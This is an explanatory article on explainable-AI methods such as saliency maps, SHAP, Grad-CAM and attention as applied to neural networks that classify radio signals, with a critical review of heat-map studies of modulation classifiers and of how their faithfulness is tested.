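# Explainable AI in wireless communications: saliency maps, SHAP and attention on radio signals

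## Radio signals and the explanation methods applied to them

Explainable AI is a set of techniques that help people understand how an AI model arrives at its output. In wireless communications, researchers apply these techniques to neural networks that process radio signals. Such networks identify how an unknown transmitter encodes its data, tell apart two devices of the same make, estimate how walls and distance have distorted a signal, choose the direction of an antenna beam, or detect a person's movements from changes in Wi-Fi reception. A neural network computes its output using thousands or millions of numerical weights learned during training, and an engineer who reads these weights learns very little about why the network produced a particular output.

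In *The RFML Ecosystem*, a survey of deep learning on radio-frequency data, Wong, Clark and colleagues (2020) point out that these networks learn correlations from their training data and behave unpredictably when the channel or noise level differs from that data. This is a practical problem because radio conditions vary so much. A good explanation might reveal which correlation a network depends on before conditions change, but nearly all the explanation methods in use come from work on photographs and text, which are rather different from radio signals.

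### From a wave to I/Q samples

A radio transmitter sends information by varying a carrier, which is a sine wave at a fixed frequency $f_c$ (for most Wi-Fi, around 2.4 or 5 billion cycles per second). Over a short moment the wave at the receiver has the form

$$r(t) = A\cos(2\pi f_c t + \varphi),$$

where $A$ is the amplitude and $\varphi$ the phase, the wave's position within its cycle. All the information lies in the comparatively slow changes of $A$ and $\varphi$. To recover them, the receiver generates its own wave at the carrier frequency. It multiplies the incoming wave by $2\cos(2\pi f_c t)$ and, separately, by $-2\sin(2\pi f_c t)$, and filters out the fast oscillations. Two slowly varying numbers remain:

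$$I = A\cos\varphi, \qquad Q = A\sin\varphi.$$

The receiver records the signal's in-phase part, $I$, and quadrature part, $Q$, at regular intervals, often millions of times per second. Engineers write each pair as one complex number, $I + jQ$, called an I/Q sample, where $j$ is the square root of $-1$.

Quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) is a common modulation, a scheme that turns bits into properties of the wave. QPSK uses four phases, 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°, all at the same amplitude, so each symbol conveys two bits. A symbol with amplitude 1 and phase 45° has $I = 0.707$ and $Q = 0.707$, and can be written as $0.707 + 0.707j$ or $1 \cdot e^{j45°}$. The four QPSK symbols form a square in the complex plane, and engineers call such a set of points a constellation.

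Most neural networks take $I$ and $Q$ as two rows of real numbers. A recording of 128 samples becomes a 2 × 128 array, which has the same format as a small greyscale image. Software written for images therefore runs on it with little or no change, which largely explains why radio researchers adopted image methods.

### Rotation, drift, noise and fading

The transmitter's and receiver's oscillators do not share a common starting phase. If they differ in phase by an angle $\theta$, every I/Q sample arrives multiplied by $e^{j\theta}$. A 45° rotation, for example, moves the symbol $0.707 + 0.707j$ to $0 + 1j$, which lies entirely in $Q$ but still represents the same two bits. The split between $I$ and $Q$ therefore depends partly on an arbitrary phase offset, and so do separate importance scores for $I$ and $Q$.

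The two oscillators also run at slightly different frequencies, and this carrier frequency offset makes the phase rotate steadily. At 2.4 GHz, an offset of 1,000 cycles per second is less than one part in a million, but it rotates the constellation by 90° in a quarter of a millisecond, which moves every QPSK symbol to its neighbour's position.

Noise adds a random value to each sample. Engineers state its severity as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), usually in decibels:

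$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\sum_n |s_n|^2 - 10\log_{10}\sum_n |\nu_n|^2,$$

with $s_n$ the signal and $\nu_n$ the noise. At 0 dB the two have equal power, and at 20 dB the signal has a hundred times more. The figure can mislead. Wong and colleagues show two signals at 0 dB of which one has far more samples per symbol. A filter can remove much of the noise from that one, so it is the easier signal to classify despite the identical SNR.

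Fading comes from reflections. The wave reaches the receiver directly and also off walls, furniture and people, and the delayed copies reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is about 12.5 cm, so a difference of some 6 cm in path length puts two copies in opposition. Moving a phone by a few centimetres can be enough to make the signal collapse. All four effects fit into one line:

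$$y[n] = e^{j(\theta + 2\pi \Delta f\, n/f_s)} \sum_k h_k\, s[n-k] + \nu[n].$$

Here $s$ is the transmitted signal, $h_k$ the complex gain of the path with a delay of $k$ samples, $\Delta f$ the frequency offset, $f_s$ the sampling rate and $\nu$ the noise. Real hardware adds other effects, including amplifier distortion and mismatched sampling clocks.

Which of these effects count as information depends on the task. Wong and colleagues note that a transmitter's imperfections are a nuisance for a network that classifies modulations, but radio fingerprinting relies on them to identify individual devices. The part of a radio signal that a correct explanation should highlight therefore also depends on the task.

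### How a Wi-Fi packet is laid out

A receiver can undo rotation, drift and fading only if it knows part of what the transmitter sent, so Wi-Fi packets contain some fixed content. The packet layout is simplest in the older 802.11a and 802.11g versions of the standard.

A packet opens with a preamble of 16 microseconds, or 320 samples at the usual 20 million samples per second. The first half of the preamble repeats a short pattern ten times, which the receiver uses to detect the packet, set its amplification and roughly estimate the frequency offset. The second half contains two copies of a longer pattern, which the receiver uses to refine that estimate and measure the channel. A 4-microsecond header then gives the data rate and the length. The payload follows, with the data and, near its beginning, the sender's address, which a neural network trained to recognise devices could easily use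 as a shortcut.

Wi-Fi sends the payload by orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), which divides the band into many narrow channels called subcarriers. A 20 MHz Wi-Fi channel has 64 of them, 312.5 kHz apart. Forty-eight carry data, twelve stay empty, and four carry pilots, known symbols by which the receiver tracks whatever drift remains. During each payload symbol of 4 microseconds, subcarrier $k$ holds one constellation point $X_k$, and the transmitter sends the sum of them all:

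$$x[n] = \sum_k X_k\, e^{j2\pi kn/64}.$$

In front of each symbol the transmitter places a copy of the symbol's last 0.8 microseconds. Late reflections of the previous symbol fall into this stretch, and the receiver discards it. A Fourier transform then separates the subcarriers again, and on each of them the whole tangle of reflections reduces to one complex factor:

$$Y_k = H_k X_k + N_k,$$

where $N_k$ is the noise on that subcarrier. Wherever the receiver knows $X_k$, it can estimate $H_k$ as $Y_k / X_k$. The estimates for all subcarriers together make up the channel state information (CSI). 5G uses the same principle with different numbers.

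In this layout, every time sample of the payload mixes contributions from 52 subcarriers, and every subcarrier extends over all the samples of a symbol. A map of importance over time therefore shows something different from a map over subcarriers, and a researcher has to decide which one to draw.

### The explanation methods

A model gives an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ a score $f(x)$ for a given class. An attribution method assigns each $x_i$ a number $a_i$ for its contribution to that score. A saliency map shows these numbers as colours laid over the input.

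**Gradient saliency** is the oldest and cheapest of the common methods. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel:

$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

A gradient saliency map uses the derivative of the network's score with respect to each pixel, and a single backward pass computes all of these derivatives. A large value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. For colour images, the map keeps the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. The method can miss important inputs when the output saturates. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so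 the method assigns no importance to the only input.

**Integrated gradients**, their remedy, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the feature, to the actual input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the saturation example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so $x$ receives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in output. In general, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, and 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral well enough. The baseline should represent a complete absence of signal. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image, but they acknowledge that an image of pure noise would also qualify. This ambiguity is harder to ignore for radio because a receiver with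 no transmitter in range records noise rather than zeros.

**Grad-CAM** works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the input and record in a feature map $A^k$ where filter $k$ responds. It belongs to the family of class activation maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each of the $Z$ positions in a feature map of the last convolutional layer, use the result as that map's weight, and keep the positive part of the weighted sum:

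$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A^k\Big).$$

The resulting map is coarse. For the image networks in the paper, it is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to fit the photograph. On I/Q samples, it usually marks stretches of time rather than single samples.

**Masking** needs no access to the model's interior. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of a photograph and watched how the classifier's output changed, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned the idea into a statistical recipe. They generate $N$ random masks $M_m$, multiply the input by each, record the scores, and average the masks with the scores as weights:

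$$a_i \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{m=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_m)\, M_m(i),$$

with $\mathbb{E}[M]$ the average value of a mask. A pixel scores highly if the class score tends to be high whenever that pixel is visible. The masks consist of large, soft-edged patches, because switching single pixels on and off can throw the classifier's output around for no good reason.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other features:

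$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all $n$ features. The number of subsets doubles with each feature, and 128 I/Q samples already amount to 256 features, so exact computation is out of the question. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, is a family of approximations. Kernel SHAP switches subsets of features on and off, records the outputs and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients are the estimates. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network, which is faster but adds assumptions.

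SHAP owes much of its standing to a theorem. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the contributions add up to the output, absent features receive nothing, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes that feature matter more. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of such methods, points out that the theorem takes as given $v(S)$, the value assigned to each set $S$ of known features, so the user must choose what a "missing" feature means. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known features. In practice, software often fills the gaps with values from other recordings, as if features were independent, although neighbouring I/Q samples are strongly dependent.

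**Attention weights** exist only in transformers and related networks. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which may be words or short runs of I/Q samples, and computes three vectors for each: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight with which token $j$ enters the new representation of token $i$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

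where $d$ is the length of the vectors, and the new representation is $\sum_j w_{ij} v_j$. These weights cost nothing extra, since the model computes them anyway. They are a poor substitute for attributions all the same. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that an input can influence the output by other routes, such as the memory cell of a recurrent network, so attention gives an incomplete picture.

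Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline zero and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value and sets the minimum. Shapley values give each input one half because the output stays at zero if only one of them changes from the baseline. They call preferring one answer to the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

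### What the eye can check

People can check a saliency map of a photograph by eye. Petsiuk and colleagues show a picture of several sheep in which a well-known classifier also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep, so anyone can see that the classifier mistook it for a cow and can guess that the training data contained few black sheep.

Selvaraju and colleagues used the same kind of inspection to improve a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added images of female doctors and male nurses, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. In another experiment, 54 untrained people compared maps from two networks that had made the same correct predictions, and on average they rated the more accurate network as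 more reliable. But when a different group saw a sharpened Grad-CAM map and had to name which of two objects it depicted, they were right only 61% of the time.

People can also judge attributions on sentences. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. For "how many townships have a population above 50?" it predicted a number, and the attributions fell on "how many". For a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, it correctly predicted yes or no, but part of the attribution fell on the word "charles". An English speaker can see that the first attribution is sensible and that the second reflects an accident of the training data.

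Wong and colleagues describe the transfer of image explanations to radio as difficult because raw radio data is hard to visualise, especially in the intermediate layers of a network. For example, a heatmap of 128 I/Q samples might mark samples 40 to 47 in red on a plot of two jagged lines. A viewer cannot tell from the shape of the lines whether the red stretch is the transition between two symbols, a burst of noise or the start of a fade. Nobody has an intuition for which eight samples should identify QPSK, and a phase rotation would redraw both lines without changing the message.

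### Faithfulness and the deletion test

Plausibility to a human judge would be a weak standard even if radio data were easy to inspect by eye. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a classifier may recognise a car by the road beneath it. A map that marks the road is then correct, but a person who expects the car to be marked will reject it. Explanations should instead be judged by their faithfulness, which Selvaraju and colleagues define as the ability to "accurately explain the function learned by the model".

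Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, noted that people could judge heatmaps only subjectively, and proposed measuring their quality by perturbing image regions in order of their scores. The version by Petsiuk and colleagues is called the deletion test. The researcher ranks all parts of the input by attribution, removes them one by one from the highest down, and records the class probability after each removal. If the top-ranked parts are the ones the model depends on, the probability drops quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an emptied or blurred input and restores the parts until the input is complete, and a fast rise in probability indicates a good explanation. Neither test needs a human judge, so both can be applied to I/Q samples. A sensible control is to remove the same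 number of parts at random, because the ranking has no value if random removal lowers the probability just as much.

One known weakness of the test is that a classifier may fail on a damaged input simply because it saw nothing like it in training. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to this whole kind of evaluation, and concluded that no empirical test they could think of separates a bad explanation from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of the damage. The result also depends on how parts of the input are removed or restored. A classifier may mistake an oval patch restored onto a blank canvas for a balloon, so Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image, while for deletion they overwrite pixels with a constant. In radio, replacing the middle of a packet with zeros creates an abrupt silence that ordinary transmitters do not produce.

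Results can also depend on which part of the curve one examines. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review that calls the procedure pixel-flipping, reports that integrated gradients produced by far the steepest drop at first and then levelled off. A method can also outperform others while agreeing only loosely with the reference. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the effect of covering patches of 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement. The older methods they tested scored between 0.168 and 0.220.

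### What wireless researchers have done with these methods

In the most recent broad overview, *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (June 2026), Xiao, Hu and colleagues cover the physical layer, the part of a wireless system that turns bits into waves and back. They think the field is at an early stage and find that most work applies methods from vision or language directly to wireless tasks, with little attention to what the parts of a radio signal mean. They want explanations that refer to pilots, subcarriers and symbols. They also want researchers to test faithfulness by masking or adding noise, check whether explanations stay stable under small changes, and report how much time and energy an explanation takes, since a receiver has to work in real time.

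The survey is limited evidence that a method works on a given task, however, because most of the explanation methods in its main table are proposals by Xiao and colleagues for models whose designers never tried to explain them. The table pairs some thirty groups of wireless models with methods in a column headed "Recommended XAI Techniques", and SHAP appears in about a third of the rows. A few entries refer to explanations that someone has built and run, such as a noise mask that finds the subcarriers a channel estimator needs. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in places that a method is only a proposal. For one group of channel estimators, for example, they warn that SHAP is not "an explanation already adopted" in the cited work.

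Some of the proposals are reasonable first guesses, such as Grad-CAM for convolutional networks that recognise jamming, but others are weak. For simple feed-forward networks that predict the best antenna beam, the table lists the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. The theorem describes what such networks could compute, so it doesn't explain why a particular network chose a particular beam.

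## Modulation classification: heat maps on constellation points

A modulation classifier identifies the modulation of an unknown signal from a short recording. Regulators can use one to find out what kind of transmitter occupies a band, and radios that share spectrum can use one to avoid interfering with their neighbours. The task suits research on explanations because people designed the modulations and know exactly how they differ. When a QPSK recording is plotted as dots in the complex plane instead of two lines over time, the four corners of a square are easy to find. An engineer can then at least partly read a heat map over those dots.

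Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Learning-based Radio Modulation Classifier*, drew heat maps of this kind for three neural networks and knew of no earlier attempt in the field. In these maps, two convolutional networks seem to rely on the paths between constellation points. A recurrent network seems to rely on the points themselves, much as a human expert would, though the evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks.

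### The RadioML2016.10a dataset

Their signals came from RadioML2016.10a, a synthetic dataset that became the standard benchmark for this task. In *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, O'Shea and West (2016) describe using the works of Shakespeare for the digital modulations, scrambled so that all symbols were equally likely, and a podcast episode for the analog ones. Software modulated this material, added simulated oscillator drift, fading and noise, then cut out recordings of 128 I/Q samples and scaled each to the same energy.

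The dataset has eleven modulations. BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK use two, four and eight phases. PAM4 uses four amplitudes, and 16QAM and 64QAM use grids of 16 and 64 points that differ in amplitude and phase. GFSK and CPFSK switch between frequencies. WB-FM, AM-DSB and AM-SSB are analog and have no constellation in the usual sense. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 recordings of each modulation at each of ten noise levels from 0 to 18 dB and trained on 88,000 of the 110,000 recordings.

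DeepSig, the company that distributes these early datasets, now offers them for historical and educational use and recommends that researchers make new ones from real data. RadioML2016.10a also has faults that affect what a heat map can show. A mistake in the noise setting doubles every SNR in decibels, so a recording labeled 18 dB has an SNR of 36 dB. The simulated frequency offset was meant to reach 500 Hz but almost always stays within 6 Hz. At the dataset's 200,000 samples per second, a recording lasts 0.64 milliseconds. An offset of 6 Hz turns the constellation by little more than 1° in that time, which is partly why the constellations in the heat maps look tidy. An offset of 500 Hz would turn it by 115° and smear every symbol along an arc.

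A different problem with the analog recordings is silence in the source audio. In *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) found that their network confused WB-FM with AM-DSB even at high SNR, and attributed this to pauses in the speech, when only the carrier remains. In RadioML2016.10a the pause is almost continuous because the generating code kept reusing the nearly silent opening of the podcast, so the recordings lack a distinguishing feature for any explanation method to find.

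### Three networks and two explanation methods

The smallest of the three networks, LeNet, has two convolutional layers and follows the design of O'Shea and colleagues. ResNet has fifteen convolutional layers in three stacks, with connections that skip over layers to make training easier. The third network, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads the samples in sequence and updates an internal memory at each step. Its design comes from *Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (2017). On recordings labeled 18 dB, LeNet reached an accuracy of about 86%, and ResNet and the LSTM each reached about 92%.

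Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM for the two convolutional networks. LeNet's last convolutional layer produces 80 feature maps, and their weighted sum gives one importance value per position in time. ResNet's pooling layers, which shorten the feature maps, were inside the stacks, so Huang and colleagues moved each one to after its stack to keep the last maps longer. They stretched the importance values to a length of 128 where necessary and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Each I/Q sample thus has a single weight $w_i$, so importance doesn't have to be divided between $I$ and $Q$.

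An LSTM has no feature maps, so for this network they searched for a mask, with a method that Fong and Vedaldi had developed for photographs. The mask replaces part of each sample with a constant $\xi$:

$$\tilde{x}_i = (1-w_i)\,x_i + \xi\, w_i.$$

A weight of 0 leaves the sample alone and a weight of 1 deletes it. An optimiser then looks for the weights that minimise

$$f(\tilde{x}) + \lambda_1 \sum_i |w_i| + \lambda_2 \sum_i |w_{i+1}-w_i|^p,$$

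where $f$ is the probability of the class that the network originally chose. The first term rewards deletions that hurt the prediction. The $\lambda_1$ term charges for every deletion, so only the samples that matter should be worth deleting, and the $\lambda_2$ term discourages abrupt jumps between neighbouring samples.

The result depends considerably on the settings. Hardly any samples are highlighted with $\lambda_1 = 0.01$, and a great many are with $\lambda_1 = 0$. Huang and colleagues chose $\lambda_1 = 0.0001$, $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, $p = 3$ and $\xi = 0.01$ after comparing plots of QPSK signals. They describe their choice of $\lambda_2$ as a compromise between lowering the probability and getting a smooth picture that makes physical sense. This is a reasonable way to make a readable figure, but it means that their expectations about QPSK helped determine what the QPSK maps look like.

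To display the weights, they plotted each recording in the complex plane and coloured its samples from yellow to red. They drew a green line between two consecutive samples if both had weights above 0.4. A threshold of 0.2 connected nearly all the samples, and a threshold of 0.8 connected almost none.

### Transitions or points

A transmitter filters its signal to keep it within its band, which makes the I/Q samples follow a curved path from one constellation point to the next. On BPSK and QPSK recordings, Huang and colleagues found that the LeNet heat maps highlighted the path between points, the ResNet maps highlighted movement near the points, and the LSTM maps highlighted samples close to the points.

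The explanation method can account for this, but the input can't, since all three networks received amplitude and phase in that comparison. Each value in a convolutional feature map summarises a window of neighbouring samples, and ResNet's pooling makes its maps coarser. If each pooling step halves the length, as is usual, the last maps have 32 positions for 128 samples. Grad-CAM therefore tends to mark connected stretches. The mask used for the LSTM has a separate weight for every sample and a penalty on the total, which favours a few isolated samples. Even if all three networks used the same features, the heat maps would probably show longer connected lines for LeNet and ResNet and scattered dots for the LSTM.

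The obvious remedy is to explain one network with both methods. Huang and colleagues note that the mask needs no access to a network's internals and should also work on convolutional networks, but when they tried it on ResNet, the optimisation failed to converge. They give no mask results for LeNet. Gradient saliency, integrated gradients or a plain sliding mask would have worked on all three networks.

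The digital signals in RadioML2016.10a have eight samples per symbol, so only about one sample in eight falls at the centre of a symbol. Unless a symbol repeats, many of the others lie on the transition to the next constellation point. A heat map that coloured samples at random would also put much of its red on transitions. The LSTM result is therefore the more interesting of the two, because its marked samples cluster where a random choice would seldom put them.

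The mask that produced the LSTM maps, however, operates on amplitude and phase, and shrinking a phase towards a constant rotates the sample. If the mask half-deletes a sample at 45°, the sample loses roughly half its amplitude and also turns to about 23°, halfway to the real axis. The network may then react to a false phase instead of the missing information that the experiment was meant to test. The false phase could be especially misleading for a sample near a constellation point, where the phase identifies the symbol.

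Huang and colleagues did not test whether deleting the samples marked by Grad-CAM changed the prediction. The mask includes a kind of deletion test, because the optimiser searches for samples whose removal lowers the probability, but they report no comparison with random deletions.

They also compared input formats. The two convolutional networks produced nearly the same maps from $I$ and $Q$ as from amplitude and phase, and accuracy differed by less than 1%. The LSTM failed to classify modulations from $I$ and $Q$, as the paper that introduced it had already found, so there were no successful classifications to explain. A possible reason, given by O'Shea and West, is that a network that treats $I$ and $Q$ as independent channels loses the polar structure of the signal, which makes phase hard to track. It is still unclear whether the LSTM relies on constellation points because of its architecture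 or because it receives the phase directly.

In this comparison, the maps for $I$ and $Q$ had higher weights and more connected samples, so Huang and colleagues concluded that this format lets convolutional networks capture "more meaningful radio features". That conclusion is doubtful because they had rescaled the weights to run from 0 to 1, and higher weights across such a map only mean that importance is spread more evenly over the recording.

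### Sixteen symbols at most

At eight samples per symbol, a recording of 128 samples holds 16 symbols. A 64QAM signal can therefore visit at most 16 of its 64 constellation points. Some symbols will repeat by chance, and for random data the expected number of different points is

$$64\left[1-\left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^{16}\right] \approx 14.$$

The same calculation for 16QAM gives about 10 of its 16 points. The classifier has to separate the two modulations using about 14 noisy points for 64QAM and 10 for 16QAM, both from a square grid, and all three networks had difficulty with this. *Distributed Deep Learning Models* gives four samples per symbol for the same dataset, while the other descriptions give eight. Even at four samples per symbol, a recording would hold 32 symbols and miss at least half of the 64QAM grid.

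The heat map depends on the message, because the message determines which constellation points appear. Two QPSK recordings with different data trace different paths through the same square of points, and the important samples fall at different times. In one of the failures that Huang and colleagues show, LeNet classified a 16QAM recording as 8PSK. Its heat map joined the highlighted samples into a ring, and the eight points of 8PSK lie on a circle. ResNet and the LSTM classified the recording correctly. On a 64QAM recording, only LeNet was correct.

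To test the effect of the message, they cut every recording into two halves of 64 samples and retrained ResNet. Accuracy fell only from 92% to 90%. But one QPSK recording that the network had classified correctly at full length covered only two of the four constellation points in its first half, and the network classified that half as BPSK. The second half covered enough of the points, and the network classified it as QPSK. Similar failures occurred for 8PSK, BPSK and PAM4.

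A short calculation gives an idea of how often this should happen. Eight random QPSK symbols use two or fewer of the four points with probability

$$\frac{6\,(2^8-2)+4}{4^8} \approx 0.023,$$

or about once in 43 half-recordings. With 16 symbols it happens about once in 11,000. Doubling the length of the recording thus almost eliminates this kind of error. O'Shea and colleagues gave a similar account of the 8PSK signals that their network mistook for QPSK: every QPSK point is also an 8PSK point, so certain messages look the same in both. For 8PSK, eight random symbols all fall on one square of four points once in 128 cases, and 16 symbols once in 32,768. Exact coincidences are rare at full length, though near misses are more common.

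This is the paper's most solid result, and it depends least on the heat maps. The cut recordings show directly that one half of a transmission can be recognisable while the other is ambiguous. The maps help to find such cases, but an ordinary constellation plot would also show that two of the four points are missing.

### Scoring the heat maps

Later researchers tried to replace inspection by eye with a number. Duggal, Gaikwad and Sinha (2023), in *Dependable modulation classifier explainer with measurable explainability*, turned signals into pictures of their constellations and trained an image network on five modulations at 0 to 10 dB. It reached a validation accuracy of 74.6%. They then applied a variant of Grad-CAM and scored each heat map by the distance between the highlighted dots and the ideal constellation points. The score runs from 0 to 1, and they consider anything above 0.5 good.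 They report averages over ten correctly and ten incorrectly classified signals of each modulation:

| Modulation | SNR, correct | Score, correct | SNR, incorrect | Score, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4PSK (QPSK) | 10 dB | 0.74 | 1 dB | 0.34 |
| 8PSK | 10 dB | 0.61 | 3 dB | 0.26 |
| 8QAM | 10 dB | 0.68 | 3 dB | 0.19 |
| 16QAM | 10 dB | 0.54 | 3 dB | 0.17 |
| 64QAM | 10 dB | 0.52 | 5 dB | 0.11 |

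The large gap in scores coincides with a large difference in noise, which has about 0.32 times the amplitude of the signal at 10 dB and about 0.89 times at 1 dB. Noise pushes all the dots away from the ideal points, so the score would drop at low SNR whichever dots the network relied on. Only a comparison of correct and incorrect classifications at the same SNR could separate the effect of noise from that of the network's choice of dots. Dense constellations pose another problem because their points are close together. In a 64QAM signal of unit average power, neighbouring points are about 0.31 apart, so even at 10 dB a highlighted dot may well lie closer to a wrong point than to its own.

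A more basic objection is that the score measures a form of plausibility, namely whether the network uses the same parts of the signal an engineer would. If a network relied on the transitions between symbols, as Huang and colleagues believe LeNet did, a faithful map would highlight those transitions and score poorly.

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Learning Model-Agnostic Explanations for Deep Learning-Based Signal Modulation Classifiers*, come closer to measuring faithfulness. Their method, MASE, needs only the classifier's outputs. It divides a signal into short stretches, generates variants in which some stretches differ from the original, and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. A model of this kind has the form

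$$f(z) \approx b_0 + \sum_s b_s z_s,$$

where $z_s$ is 1 if stretch $s$ is intact and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $b_s$ is then the importance of that stretch. Working with stretches keeps the number of coefficients small and respects the dependence between neighbouring samples. Tian and colleagues also generate the variants so that they stay within the distribution of real signals. This avoids the damaged inputs that make plain masking hard to interpret.

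They tested MASE on four classifiers and two real-world datasets, measuring faithfulness, sensitivity, robustness and computing time. They report 44.7% better faithfulness, 30.6% better robustness and 44.1% lower sensitivity than two earlier methods. These figures are relative, so they rank the methods but don't show how faithful the best one is. The comparison of LeNet, ResNet and the LSTM needed a method like this, which treats every classifier as a black box, because any difference between the maps would then have to come from the networks.

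In *A Trustworthy Optimization Method for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Wang, Zhang and Tang (2026) applied two attribution methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, to $I$ and $Q$ and to amplitude and phase, and checked the attributions against the known physical properties of each modulation. DeepLIFT runs the network on the actual input and on a baseline, compares each neuron's activation in the two runs, and passes the differences back layer by layer to give each input feature its share of the total change in output.

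Both methods need a baseline, and the right choice depends on the coordinates. Zero is a natural baseline for $I$ and $Q$, at least without noise, but not for phase, where zero is a direction like any other and BPSK or 8PSK may use it as a symbol. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025), which uses SHAP to protect classifiers against attack, also states that a baseline suitable for all signals is hard to find.

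Wang and colleagues then used the attributions as weights on the original signal, so that the decisive parts stood out more, and left the network's structure unchanged. Accuracy rose by about 12% for a convolutional network and 7% for an LSTM. The gain suggests that the attributions contain useful information about the signal, but it is only indirect evidence that they are faithful, because weights that just suppressed the noisiest samples might also help. The check against signal physics and their constellation-based score have the same limitation as the score by Duggal and colleagues. A network that exploited a quirk of the simulator would fail the check even if the attributions described it perfectly.

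Simple heat maps are still in use. Mosquera-Trujillo, Lugo-Rojas and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Kernel Learning for Interpretable Automatic Modulation Classification*, applied a Grad-CAM variant to the RadioML2016.10a dataset. They acknowledge that gradient-based maps can mislead and call their use of them "first-level interpretability". They chose these maps because better methods take more computation.

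### Predicting named properties first

Heat maps mark where in a signal something important happens and leave the viewer to work out what it is. Wong and McPherson (2021), in *Explainable Neural Network-based Modulation Classification via Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the vocabulary into the classifier instead. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A convolutional network $g$ reads the I/Q samples and estimates a handful of named properties, and a small second network $f$ chooses the modulation from those estimates alone:

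$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

Wong and McPherson used five properties. Four are binary and indicate whether the signal is analog and whether its amplitude, phase and frequency carry information. The fifth encodes the number of symbols $M$ as $1/\log_2 M$, or as 0 for modulations that have no such number. QPSK, for instance, is digital and phase-modulated with $M = 4$, so its fifth value is $1/2$. If the classifier mistakes QPSK for 8PSK, an engineer can see that it recognised the phase modulation but got the number of symbols wrong.

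They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the second network learns from the true properties. In sequential training, it learns from the first network's estimates. In joint training, both parts learn together from a combined objective. Each version had to recognise eight modulations and pure noise, in simulated recordings of 128 samples without fading. A second test used SNRs just outside the training range of 0 to 20 dB:

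| Model | Accuracy, trained SNRs | Accuracy, SNRs outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 86.22% | 68.36% |
| Independent | 86.67% | 71.51% |
| Sequential | 86.93% | 70.37% |
| Joint | 87.24% | 68.80% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, although people often assume that explainable models must perform worse. The differences at trained SNRs are too small to prove an advantage. Independent training's three-point gain at noise levels absent from training is more interesting.

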